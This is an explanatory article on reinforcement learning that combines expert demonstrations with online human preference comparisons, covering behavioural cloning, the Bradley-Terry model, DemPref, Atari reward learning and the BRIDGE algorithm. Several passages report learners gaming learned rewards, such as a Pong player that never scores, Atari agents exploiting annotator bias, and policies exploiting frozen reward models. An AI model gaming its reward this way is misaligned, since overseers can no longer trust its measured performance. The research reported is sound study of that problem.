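# Combining Expert Demonstrations with Online Preference Queries in Reinforcement Learning

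## What do demonstrations and comparisons each tell a learner?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward it receives in future. This works well when somebody can specify the reward, as with the score of a video game, but for many tasks nobody can. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be calculated from the robot's sensor readings, and it is far from clear what formula would measure how well an egg is scrambled. If the formula is only a rough approximation, the learner may find behaviour that earns a high reward but that the designer never wanted.

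Demonstrations and comparisons are two common ways to teach a learner. An expert can demonstrate the task while a computer records it, and the learner copies the recordings. Or the learner can make its own attempts while a person repeatedly judges which of two is better, which is called preference-based reinforcement learning. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) notes that developers of language models often use both, starting with demonstrations. The two methods miss different information, and any case for combining them depends on what each one misses.

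### Copying the expert

At each step, the learner is in a state (such as the position of a robot's joints or the text written so far) and picks an action. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or the probabilities of the possible actions. Running a policy from start to finish produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions, and the number of steps in it is the horizon. A demonstration is an expert's trajectory, recorded without rewards.

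Behavioural cloning turns demonstrations into a supervised learning problem, of the same type as labelling photographs. Each recorded state is a question, and the expert's action is the right answer. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard version as the first stage of BRIDGE, their algorithm for combining demonstrations with comparisons. It picks the policy that maximises

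$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log \pi_h(a_h^i \mid s_h^i)$$

Here i runs over the n demonstrations and h over the H steps of each, and the term inside the logarithm is the probability the policy gives to the expert's action. Negating the sum gives the log loss, which is to be minimised. The loss on a step is about 0.1 if the policy gave the expert's action a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. The log loss therefore heavily penalises a policy for treating the expert's action as almost impossible.

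Training of this kind measures the policy only on states that the expert visited, but in use, the policy's own actions determine which states come next. Suppose an expert driver always kept to the middle of the road, and the cloned policy steers a little too far left on one bend. The car is now nearer the edge of the road than in any recording, so the policy has no similar example to follow and is more likely to err again. Another error takes the car further out, where the recordings help even less. Researchers call this compounding error.

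Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show how errors can compound when a policy imitates an expert. A policy that errs with probability ε on the expert's states would make an expected εT errors over T steps if each error stayed isolated. But one error may throw the policy off for all the remaining steps, and the expected extra cost can then reach εT². With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, isolated errors would come to 0.1 per attempt. If the first error spoils every later step, the expected total is about 5, and the general bound allows 10. The bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the cost does grow with the square of T.

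Their remedy was DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner acts, the expert supplies the correct action for each state the learner reached, and the learner trains again on the old and new data together. The cost then grows only in proportion to T, provided the expert could recover from a wrong action within a few steps, but the expert has to be available throughout training.

Quadratic growth has since turned out to be partly a product of how people measured the errors. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with the log loss and compared whole trajectories where earlier proofs had counted single wrong actions. Take an expert who always does the same thing in the same state. The gap in total reward between expert and clone is then at most of the order of

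$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where R is the largest total reward that an attempt can earn, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of demonstrations. The older bound had the horizon as an extra factor. To get rid of it, Foster and colleagues assume that the expert's policy is among the candidates and that a candidate uses the same parameters at every step. Under those assumptions, an expert on call gives no general advantage over a fixed set of recordings. Experts who act partly at random are harder to copy, and for them quadratic growth can return when rewards arrive at every step.

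Robots differ because their actions are continuous quantities such as torques, which a learner never copies exactly, and the proof by Foster and colleagues relies on a measure of closeness that counts even a tiny discrepancy as a complete mismatch. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed systems that settle down by themselves after a disturbance and have smooth, predictable experts, yet any smooth, deterministic clone has an error that grows exponentially with the horizon. They used a pair of systems that the demonstrations are not enough to tell apart, so that a policy that imitates the expert well enough for one system destabilises the other. This is a worst case, and Foster and colleagues saw no growth with the horizon in a simulated walking task that also had continuous actions.

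Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that two common robotics practices prevent the exponential growth of errors without consulting the expert again after the demonstrations are recorded. Action chunking, where the policy commits to a short sequence of actions before observing the state again, is enough when the system is stable by itself. Otherwise, the laboratory can add random noise to the expert's actions during recording, so that the demonstrations include small disturbances and the expert's recovery from them. This second method still assumes that the expert's control keeps the system stable.

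However, even perfect imitation only matches the expert. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) argues for learning a reward as well, partly because training against a learned reward can take a learner significantly beyond human performance, while imitation cannot.

### Judging two attempts

In a comparison, or query, a person says which of two trajectories is better. People give marks out of ten inconsistently, though such marks would seem to contain more information. Christiano and colleagues found consistent comparisons much easier to obtain than consistent scores, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes comparing as often the easier and more reliable task.

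To learn from the answers, one needs an assumption about how they arise. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. Each trajectory has a hidden score s, and the chance that a person prefers A to B depends on the difference between the two scores through the logistic function:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s(A)-s(B))}}$$

When two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring option's chance rises to 52% when the scores differ by 0.1, 73% when they differ by 1, and 95% when they differ by 3. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any prediction, so comparisons can't determine the zero point of the scale.

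A learner gets very little from each comparison of a near-identical pair, as in the 52% case. If many people judged the same pair, ordinary sampling arithmetic suggests it would take about 1,600 answers for the majority to be two standard errors above 50% when the true chance is 52%, compared with about 19 when it is 73%.

A comparison can be informative even when the person is torn between the two trajectories. Theorists often summarise a trajectory as an embedding, a fixed list of numbers (average speed, jerkiness, distance to the goal), and compute its score as a weighted sum of them. Macuglia and colleagues assume that the learner knows the embedding and lacks only the weights. According to Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, the information in one answer in such models is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a given answer, multiplied by a term that grows with the square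 of the differences between the two embeddings. The first factor is largest at p = 0.5, when the person is equally likely to choose either trajectory. Near-identical trajectories still make poor questions, because the second factor is almost zero. The person may be just as torn between a fast, jerky attempt and a slow, smooth one, but that answer is valuable because it helps show how they trade speed against smoothness.

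With the formula in hand, fitting a reward model is routine. The reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that gives a number to each step of behaviour. For each comparison on file:

1. Add up the network's numbers over each of the two trajectories to get two scores.
2. Put the scores into the Bradley-Terry formula to get a predicted probability for the answer that the person actually gave.
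3. Take minus the logarithm of that probability as the loss.
4. Adjust the network's parameters slightly to reduce the average loss over the stored answers, and repeat.

Suppose the network predicts that A wins with a probability of 73%. If the person chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.31, and the adjustment raises B's score relative to A's. The fitted network can then score behaviour that nobody has judged, so a few hundred answers can guide millions of training steps. Errors arise because the scores for unfamiliar behaviour are extrapolations.

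### The 2017 experiments

Earlier researchers had learned from preferences, mostly in small problems or with hand-designed features. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used preferences to train neural networks without demonstrations or access to the true reward. While a policy acted in the environment and trained on the predicted reward, a person compared pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, and a reward model trained on the answers so far. Raters could call a tie, which counted as half a vote for each clip, or say that they could not tell, and the program then dropped the pair. The reward model allowed for a 10% chance that a rater had answered at random, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

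| Task | Human answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most games, at or above the true-reward level on some |
| One-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Consistent backflips after less than an hour of human time |
| Two-legged runner moving on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour |
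| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | about 1,300 | Stayed level for much of the episode |

The backflip is striking because it had no reward function, and it is hard to see how a person could have demonstrated it with that robot's joints. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the learner's interactions with its environment.

The evidence for real human answers is weaker than it appears in the table. Each human-feedback curve comes from a single run, while those for simulated raters come from three to five. Team members, rather than outside contractors, answered the queries for two of the robot tasks and all three new behaviours. On the robot tasks, a human answer was worth between half and one simulated answer, except on one task where human answers worked better. In the game Qbert, the learner trained on human answers never got past the first level,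 perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

In one variation, Christiano and colleagues collected all the (simulated) answers to preference queries at the start of training, and performance was poor. As the policy changed, it reached behaviour that no comparison had covered, and the reward model captured only part of what mattered there. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never scored, so rallies went on endlessly. The researchers concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

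### Many bits and one bit

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both demonstrations and comparisons as choices. In a comparison, the person picks one of two trajectories they are shown, while in a demonstration, the expert implicitly picks one trajectory from all those they could have performed. They illustrate this with a small grid that has a rug between the start and the goal. The reward has unknown weights for walking on the rug, getting it dirty and reaching the goal.

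Suppose a person compares two paths to a goal, one over a rug and one around it. If the person is reliable and prefers the path around the rug, the learner can eliminate the rewards under which walking on the rug is good, which are half of the candidates. The learner still can't tell whether the goal is worth reaching, because both paths end there. If an expert instead demonstrates the path around the rug, the learner can eliminate the same rewards, because the expert could have stepped on the rug's edge. It can also eliminate those under which the goal is bad, because the expert could have stopped short of it. The demonstration therefore leaves fewer candidate rewards than the comparison.

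A choice among N fixed options conveys at most log₂ N bits. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) derives this limit for the choice among finished training runs. A comparison between two options therefore conveys at most one bit, or about 1.6 bits if the rater can also call a tie. In a demonstration where an expert picks one of four moves at each of 50 steps, the expert selects one of 4⁵⁰ sequences, so the demonstration conveys at most 100 bits.

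But these ceilings are a poor guide to usefulness. Most of the 100 bits concern what the expert did, and a learner can copy all of it without knowing why. An expert who went round the rug may have wanted to keep it clean, or the light may have been better on that side. A single demonstration fits many rewards, and it doesn't show what to do in a corner of the room that the expert never entered. One bit from a comparison can be enough to choose between an excellent candidate and a useless one, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* also points out.

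The main advantage of comparisons is that a person can compare any two behaviors the learner can produce, including those that reach states outside every demonstration and those that no expert could match. A query can also address one specific uncertainty. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes demonstrations as informative at a high level but noisy and liable to miss aspects of the reward, while preferences settle particular ambiguities. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found in simulated grid worlds that comparisons become more informative than demonstrations when the person acts very erratically.

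A comparison ranks two attempts but doesn't show the learner how to make a better one. This is inefficient early in training, when both attempts are poor. In the 2017 robot experiments, 175 of the 700 comparisons used clips from a policy with random parameters. A policy cloned from demonstrations could have supplied more sensible clips from the first query.

### Regret and the three costs

Offline data are collected before training begins, and online data are collected during training. Demonstrations are usually offline. Comparisons can be either, but the Pong result is a reason to collect at least some of them online.

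The usual measure of success for an online learner is regret, the total value lost over training relative to always using the best policy. Macuglia and colleagues define it for comparisons. In each of T rounds, the learner selects two policies, runs each once and receives one answer. The loss in that round is the best policy's expected score minus the average of the two:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[s(\pi^*)-\frac{s(\pi_t^1)+s(\pi_t^2)}{2}\right]$$

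If the best policy scores 10 and the learner tries policies that score 8 and 6, the round adds 3 to the regret, which is the average of the two shortfalls. If the learner never improves, its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. If regret grows only with the square root of T, four times as many rounds double the total regret and halve the average per round.

Comparing papers requires some caution because Foster and colleagues use "regret" for the gap between the expert and one finished policy. They measure that policy against the expert, good or bad, and ignore performance during training. The definition above instead measures every attempt against the best available policy. BRIDGE's analysis assumes that the expert is optimal, so the expert and the best available policy set the same standard.

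Regret also combines things that a practitioner pays for separately. A demonstration requires someone who can perform the task through the learner's own controls, which may be impossible for a machine with many joints and an unfamiliar shape. A human answer requires only someone who can recognise good behaviour. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a one- or two-sentence description and got an answer every three to five seconds. They estimated that 5,000 answers take about five hours of work, which costs 36 dollars at the American minimum wage, or less than a cent each.

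The third resource a learner uses is trials in the world. In those Atari experiments, trials cost almost nothing, since a whole training run of 50 million steps took about 25 dollars of computing. Christiano and colleagues could reasonably say that trials are often far cheaper than human attention. Macuglia and colleagues start from the opposite situation, in which a policy trained from scratch on a physical robot can break the hardware long before it has learned anything. A method that needs fewer human answers but many more trials is therefore a good choice in a simulator and may be a terrible one on a factory floor.

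## How can demonstrations and comparisons be combined?

A designer can use demonstrations in four ways: to set the learner's starting policy, to inform its beliefs about the reward, to supply training data, or to limit how far it may move from the expert. The choice determines what the learner still has to learn from comparisons. Systems often combine several of these uses. BRIDGE, for instance, clones the expert and then keeps the learner near the clone.

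### Clone first, then compare

The simplest design is to train a policy by behavioural cloning on the demonstrations, then fine-tune it with preference-based reinforcement learning. Macuglia and colleagues call this the core technique behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained first to imitate examples of good answers and then on people's preferences. Raters see sensible attempts from the first query, but the reward model has to learn what makes one attempt better than another from the comparisons alone. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* warns that when training uses demonstrations first and preferences second, the learner may forget what only the demonstrations could teach it.

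The second stage normally needs a reward model and a reinforcement learning algorithm to maximise the predicted reward. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) uses neither and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. The method is motivated by an objection to the usual assumption that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. Suppose a robot earns a reward only when it reaches a goal, and two clips both end before it gets there. The robot moves towards the goal in the first clip and away from it in the second. Both clips have a total reward of zero, so the usual model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either, though most people would prefer the first.

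Hejna and colleagues instead assume that people judge how good each action was compared with what the best policy would have done. If the best policy also keeps some randomness in its choices (a common assumption in this field), that quantity is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the best policy gives to the action. The policy can therefore do the scoring itself:

$$s(\tau)=\alpha\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

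Here α sets the scale and γ, a number just below 1, gives later steps slightly less weight. Training puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy to make people's actual answers more likely. Take two clips of two steps each, with α and γ both set to 1. If the policy gives each action a probability of 0.5 in the first clip and 0.25 in the second, the formula gives an 80% chance that a person will choose the first clip. If the person chooses it, training makes the first clip's actions more probable relative to the second's.

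A fixed set of comparisons can't determine the policy everywhere, because many policies fit the answers equally well, including some that favour actions that appear in no clip. Hejna and colleagues therefore give the losing clip less weight in the formula, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded behaviour.

The method was tested on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using recordings from policies that succeeded about half the time and simulated answers to the comparisons. With 2,500 clips and an answer for every pair, success rates were 3 to 21 percentage points higher than those of a policy that only imitated the preferred clips. Behaviour cloning before the preference training helped on some tasks and hurt on others. This is weak evidence about expert demonstrations, because the cloned behaviour was mediocre and came from the same clips as the comparisons. The experiment also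 used only offline comparisons, so it doesn't show what happens when the learner can ask new questions.

### Demonstrations as a prior belief

In the second design, the learner uses the demonstrations to estimate what the person wants. It starts with a probability for each possible set of reward weights, raises the probability of weights that would explain the demonstrations, and then uses comparisons to choose among the weights that remain plausible.

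Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, did this in an algorithm called DemPref, parts of which they had published in 2019. They compute a trajectory's score as a weighted sum w · φ(τ), where φ(τ) is a known embedding and w contains the unknown weights. They assume that a person is more likely to demonstrate a trajectory with a higher score, in proportion to

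$$\exp\big(\beta\, w\cdot\phi(\tau)\big)$$

The number β measures how reliable the demonstrator is. At β = 0 the demonstration carries no information, and a large β means the person almost always performs the best trajectory. Bıyık and colleagues used 0.02 in most experiments, so they treated demonstrations as very noisy. The learner's initial belief in each w is its prior probability multiplied by this expression for every demonstration. After a comparison, the learner multiplies its belief in each w by the Bradley-Terry probability that a person with those weights would have given that answer, then rescales the beliefs to sum to 1.

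The following example uses made-up numbers. A robot arm has to reach a goal past an obstacle, and each trajectory's embedding contains two numbers, progress towards the goal and clearance from the obstacle. The learner considers three possible pairs of weights, all equally likely at first. An expert demonstrates a trajectory with embedding (4, 2), and β is 0.5. The learner then shows the person a fast trajectory, (3, 1), and a careful one, (1, 4), and the person chooses the careful one.

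| Weights (progress, clearance) | Belief after the demonstration | Chance of choosing the careful trajectory | Belief after the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.3) | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 32% | 65% | 38% |
| (0.3, 0.9) | 24% | 89% | 39% |

Progress looked most important after the demonstration, and one answer reversed that. But the demonstration still affects the result. Without it, the same answer would have given the third pair a probability of 49% and the second pair 35%. The demonstration makes the two almost equally probable, so the next question should distinguish between them.

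DemPref's formula for the initial belief leaves out a divisor that may matter. To get a true probability for a demonstration, one has to divide by the sum of the same expression over every trajectory the person could have performed, and that sum depends on the weights. If every possible trajectory makes a lot of progress, a demonstration with a lot of progress is no evidence of how much the person values it, but DemPref's formula would still raise the weight on progress.

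Bıyık and colleagues also argue that the demonstrations should come first. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it is given, but a learner that has already seen it can choose better questions. This argument is convincing for a single question but less so for a series, because DemPref picks each question for its immediate value, a method the researchers acknowledge has no theoretical guarantee. In their simulations, putting the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better.

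In another set of simulations, the researchers measured how many comparisons one demonstration saves. A simulated person with known reward weights answered comparison queries about a driving task, a lunar lander and a robot arm. The researchers scored the learned weights by how closely their direction matched that of the true weights. With one demonstration and 10 queries, DemPref reached a score that took 30 queries without a demonstration in the driving task, 35 with the lander and 20 with the arm. One demonstration therefore replaced 10 to 25 queries. These figures are approximate, since each experiment ran only eight times and the paper describes runs of 25 queries, which conflicts with the figures of 30 and 35.

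More demonstrations didn't always help. Three worked better than one with the lander and early in the driving task, but worse with the robot arm. Bıyık and colleagues blame lower-quality demonstrations, which made the learner confident in the wrong weights. The missing sum could be another cause, since its effect grows with each demonstration.

Fifteen people then taught a physical robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and staying close to the table. Each person used one system that inferred the reward from five demonstrations alone and another that used one demonstration and their answers to 15 comparison queries. The two systems had performed about equally well in simulation, but participants judged that the robot trained with comparisons did the task better, and more of them wanted to use that system again. Both differences were statistically significant.

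This is largely because people found the arm hard to control, so their demonstrations were poor. The demonstration-only system also tended to overvalue avoiding the obstacle. In a test where the obstacle stood closer to the robot, it sometimes didn't try to reach the goal. However, participants didn't find the system with comparisons any easier to use. Each question took about 45 seconds to generate, so 15 questions meant about 11 minutes of waiting. The study also had no group that used comparisons alone, so it shows only that comparisons help people who have given demonstrations. The evidence that demonstrations reduce the number of comparisons needed comes from the simulations.

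The approach depends on somebody choosing the right features in advance, and the score has to be a weighted sum of them. In a video game where the learner sees only pixels, nobody knows what the features should be.

### Demonstrations as training data

The third design avoids this by training neural networks on data that includes the demonstrations. The main early example is *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, by Borja Ibarz and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI. It builds on the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues and adds three games that require so much exploration that they are very hard to play well without demonstrations.

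Their learner estimates how much future reward each action will bring, and it trains on a replay buffer, a store of past steps that it samples again and again. The demonstrations enter at several points:

1. The policy first trains on the demonstrations alone, as in the clone-first design.
2. The new policy plays the game, and an annotator compares 500 pairs of clips, each 1.7 seconds long.
3. As an option, a program pairs each of those clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and records the demonstration as the winner. This adds 1,000 comparisons without any human work.
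4. The reward model trains on all these answers, and the policy trains on the demonstrations again, now with predicted rewards.
5. The policy then plays for 50 million steps, while the annotator answers 6,300 more queries and the reward model keeps training.

The replay buffer holds a million of the learner's own steps and discards the oldest as new ones arrive, but it keeps the demonstrations permanently. Each time the learner samples a demonstrated step, an extra term in the loss pushes the estimated value of the expert's action above that of every other action by a fixed margin. The demonstrations therefore influence the policy throughout training. The learner has to use the comparisons to work out which parts of the expert's behaviour earn reward and what to do in situations the expert never met.

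Ibarz and colleagues tested nine games, using 3 to 9 recordings of an expert playing each one. They compared the full schedule of 6,800 answers with schedules of 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. A program simulated most of the answers by looking up the true game score. The table gives average scores with the full schedule of simulated answers.

| Game | Expert | Comparisons only | Comparisons, demonstrations and automatic labels |
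|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Hero | 71,023 | not listed | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |

Demonstrations made the most difference in Qbert and the last three games in the table. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, a player has to do many things right before scoring any points. A learner without demonstrations almost never gets that far, so both clips in a pair are usually worthless and it learns nothing from the answer. In Qbert, 1,133 answers with demonstrations gave better results than 6,800 without.

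Ibarz and colleagues say that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Annotators answered about 750 queries an hour, so the full schedule of queries takes about nine hours. The demonstrations took between 12 and 84 minutes per game at the recorded speed of 15 steps per second. The longest, for Qbert, more than made up for about seven and a half hours of answers. A fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement. This resembles the DemPref result, where one demonstration provided most of the benefit.

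In other games, demonstrations made little difference or hurt performance. The expert was relatively poor at Enduro, and the learner did better without them. Gradually removing the term that favours the expert's actions improved performance in Enduro but reduced it in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so the best setting depends on how good the expert is.

Adding comparisons improved on imitation alone in most games. According to the paper's abstract, the combination beat imitation in seven games, but the results section excludes only Private Eye, which would make eight. In Private Eye, comparisons made the cloned policy much worse unless the automatic labels were also used. The combined learner still finished well below the expert in six of the nine games. The reward model isn't always the cause. With the true game score as its reward, the same algorithm reached only 4,640 in Montezuma's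 Revenge, but in Hero it reached 106,000, three times its result with the learned reward.

### How the reward models failed

Real annotators were about as good as the simulated ones in most games, better in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. They made mistakes on 5 to 10% of pairs, which had little effect except in Montezuma's Revenge. Their tendency to reward what looked like good play was a bigger problem. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the learner sometimes benefited from missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised dying, which doesn't lower the score, and the learner became passive.

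Ibarz and colleagues also froze a reward model from a successful run and used it to train a new policy from scratch. This did not work significantly better than the original training in any game, even though the reward model had already learned from all 6,800 answers, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it worked much worse. The predicted reward kept rising while the actual score collapsed, because the new policy had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly rated highly, a problem known as reward hacking. Lasting reward hacking occurred only with frozen models, because when annotators kept answering queries during training, the bad behaviour soon appeared in the clips and they marked it down.

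The 2017 experiments suggested that online comparisons are needed, and they are still needed when the demonstrations are good. Demonstrations give the reward model examples of success, but not of the strange behaviour that a learner may discover by itself.

Using demonstrations also made the learner sensitive to small visual differences. The researchers had blanked out the score on the screen so that the learner couldn't read it. When they accidentally blanked a slightly different area in the demonstrations, the learner's score fell to zero in the games where it relied on demonstrations most. A slightly moved camera might cause similar trouble for a physical robot.

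### Newer versions of the same idea

In the 2018 system, the automatic labels compared demonstrations only with the learner's first attempts. LEOPARD, the algorithm in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, keeps comparing them with the learner's behaviour throughout training. It treats a demonstration as the winner in a contest against all the learner's trajectories in the batch, and it fits the reward model to make this win likely:

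$$P(\text{demonstration wins})=\frac{e^{R(\tau_{\text{demo}})}}{e^{R(\tau_{\text{demo}})}+\sum_k e^{R(\tau_k)}}$$

If the reward model gives the demonstration a score of 2 and each of three attempts by the learner a score of 0, the predicted chance that the demonstration is preferred to all three is 71%, and training raises this probability. Ordinary comparisons go into the same loss, so the reward model learns from both kinds of data throughout training. LEOPARD can also use failed demonstrations, which it ranks below the learner's attempts.

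The researchers compared LEOPARD with the usual approach, which uses demonstrations first and then comparisons, and with an earlier method that combines both signals. LEOPARD did considerably better in all four simulated environments, with 16 runs per method in each. Some of the advantage may come from a ranking of the demonstrations, which LEOPARD received but the other methods couldn't use. With roughly the same total amount of feedback, the best results in two of the environments came from demonstrations alone rather than a mix of the two.

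The rule that demonstrations are always preferred to the learner's own behavior fails once the learner outperforms the expert, as happened in Enduro. The LEOPARD experiments were unlikely to reveal this problem because their demonstrations came from policies trained on the true reward.

*OHP-RL* (2026) uses each human correction of a robot as both a demonstration and a comparison. A person watches the robot and takes over when it is about to do something wrong. The program records the person's action as preferred to the one the robot proposed in the same state. It stores these pairs in a separate buffer, which starts with a small set of expert demonstrations. The robot also learns from ordinary rewards, so the corrections can guide it without defining the whole task. The person has to supervise the robot as it works, much as DAgger needed an expert on call, but steps in only to correct it.

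Demonstrations can also help interpret comparisons that people have already made. If someone prefers one 50-step trajectory to another, we can't tell from their answer which steps made the difference. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for the most similar moments in the expert demonstrations and gives more weight to steps that closely match them, while still using the comparison to determine which trajectory is better. This could credit the wrong steps if the trajectory was preferred because of something the expert never did.

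### The cloned policy as an anchor

In the fourth design, the learner trains on comparisons but has to stay near the cloned policy. The designer can enforce this with a penalty or a hard limit.

With a penalty, the learner may move away from the clone if the predicted gain is worth the cost. The standard choice is a KL penalty, where training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[s(\tau)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{\text{clone}}\big)$$

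The KL term is zero when the two policies behave identically and grows as they diverge, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Developers of language models commonly use this form, and theorists study it as demonstration-regularized reinforcement learning. A hard limit instead restricts the learner to policies within a fixed distance of the clone. Macuglia and colleagues chose a hard limit for BRIDGE and measure the distance with the Hellinger distance.

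The penalty and the hard limit behave differently when the reward model makes a large mistake. Suppose a task has one step and two actions, and the clone chooses the risky action 1% of the time. The reward model wrongly scores that action 5 points above the safe one. With λ = 1, the best policy under the penalty chooses the risky action 60% of the time. If the error is 10 points, it does so 99.6% of the time. Under a hard limit of 0.2 on the Hellinger distance, it can't exceed 14%, however large the error. But the hard limit would restrict the learner just as much if the reward model were right and the risky action were better.

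The penalty weight λ is also difficult to set. If the reward model's scores double, the same λ has only half the effect, and Hejna and colleagues found one widely used algorithm very sensitive to this setting in their robot tasks. A hard limit doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, but someone has to choose its radius. If the radius is too small, it excludes the best policy, and the learner can't reach that policy however many comparisons it gets.

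In both versions, the comparisons only have to rank policies reasonably close to the expert's. This should take fewer answers than searching everywhere, provided there is a good policy nearby. The four designs therefore require different things of the expert:

| Design | What the demonstrations change | What the comparisons settle | Assumption about the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone first, then compare | The starting policy | The entire reward | Good enough to provide a useful start, though possibly worse than the final policy |
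| Prior belief | The initial probabilities of the reward weights | Which of the plausible weights are right | More likely to perform trajectories with higher scores, with a known level of noise |
| Training data | The reward model's examples and the learner's replay buffer | Which behaviour earns reward, including behaviour the expert never showed | Better than the learner's attempts that the program ranks below the demonstrations, and usually right about the best action |
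| Anchor with a penalty | The cost of moving away from the clone | Whether a change is worth that cost | Close enough to a good policy that the penalty doesn't outweigh the improvement |
| Anchor with a hard limit | The set of policies the learner may use | Which policy in the set is best | Close enough that the set contains a good policy; BRIDGE's analysis assumes an optimal expert |

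## How can demonstrations limit what the learner tries online?

BRIDGE uses the demonstrations to restrict which policies the learner may try. Before making any preference queries, the algorithm collects the policies that behave much like the cloned policy, and it draws both attempts in every later comparison from this set. Macuglia and colleagues (ICLR 2026) describe their work as the first principled analysis of learning from demonstrations offline and then from preferences online.

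The name stands for Bounded Regret with Imitation Data and Guided Exploration, and the algorithm works like this:

1. Clone the expert's policy from the demonstrations, and use the same recordings to estimate how the environment responds to actions.
2. Build a confidence set, which contains every policy within a certain distance of the clone.
3. Fit the weights of the score to the answers so far.
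4. Discard each policy in the set that can no longer be the best.
5. From the policies that remain, pick the two whose comparison is most uncertain, run each once, and ask the person which trajectory is better.
6. Add the answer and the new observations to the data, and return to step 3.

When the rounds run out, BRIDGE returns the remaining policy with the highest estimated score.

### Estimating the dynamics

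An environment's dynamics are the probabilities of each possible next state, given the current state and action. BRIDGE estimates them to predict what a policy would do without running it. In a small world with finitely many states, it does this by counting. If the expert moved right from one square 8 times and reached the next square 6 times, the estimated chance of reaching it is 75%.

The learner's own attempts later add to the same counts:

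$$\hat P_t(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{D(s,a,s')+L_t(s,a,s')}{D(s,a)+L_t(s,a)}$$

D is the count from the demonstrations, and L_t is the count from the learner's attempts up to round t. The numerator counts how often action a in state s led to state s′, and the denominator counts how often anyone took action a in state s. If the learner moves right from the same square 12 more times and succeeds in 11 of them, the estimate becomes 17 out of 20, or 85%.

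The demonstrations include only actions the expert chose, so BRIDGE starts with no data on what other actions do. For deterministic policies, this missing data doesn't matter when BRIDGE measures how far a policy is from the clone.

### Measuring the distance between policies

BRIDGE compares policies by the trajectories they produce. A policy gives each possible trajectory a probability, and the squared Hellinger distance between two policies is

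$$H^2(\pi,\pi')=1-\sum_{\tau}\sqrt{P^{\pi}(\tau)\,P^{\pi'}(\tau)}$$

where the sum runs over all trajectories τ, and the two probabilities under the root are those of producing τ with each policy. If the policies produce every trajectory equally often, the sum is 1 and the distance is 0. If they have no trajectory in common, the sum is 0 and the distance is 1.

Computing this sum term by term is impractical. With only 5 states and 4 actions, an 8-step task with a fixed starting state has about 5 billion possible trajectories. Macuglia and colleagues found a much simpler way to calculate and interpret the sum for deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. As long as two such policies agree, they give a trajectory the same probability, because the dynamics are the same. Once they choose different actions, neither can produce the other's trajectory, so the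 terms for those trajectories are zero. Only trajectories on which the two policies agree from start to finish remain in the sum.

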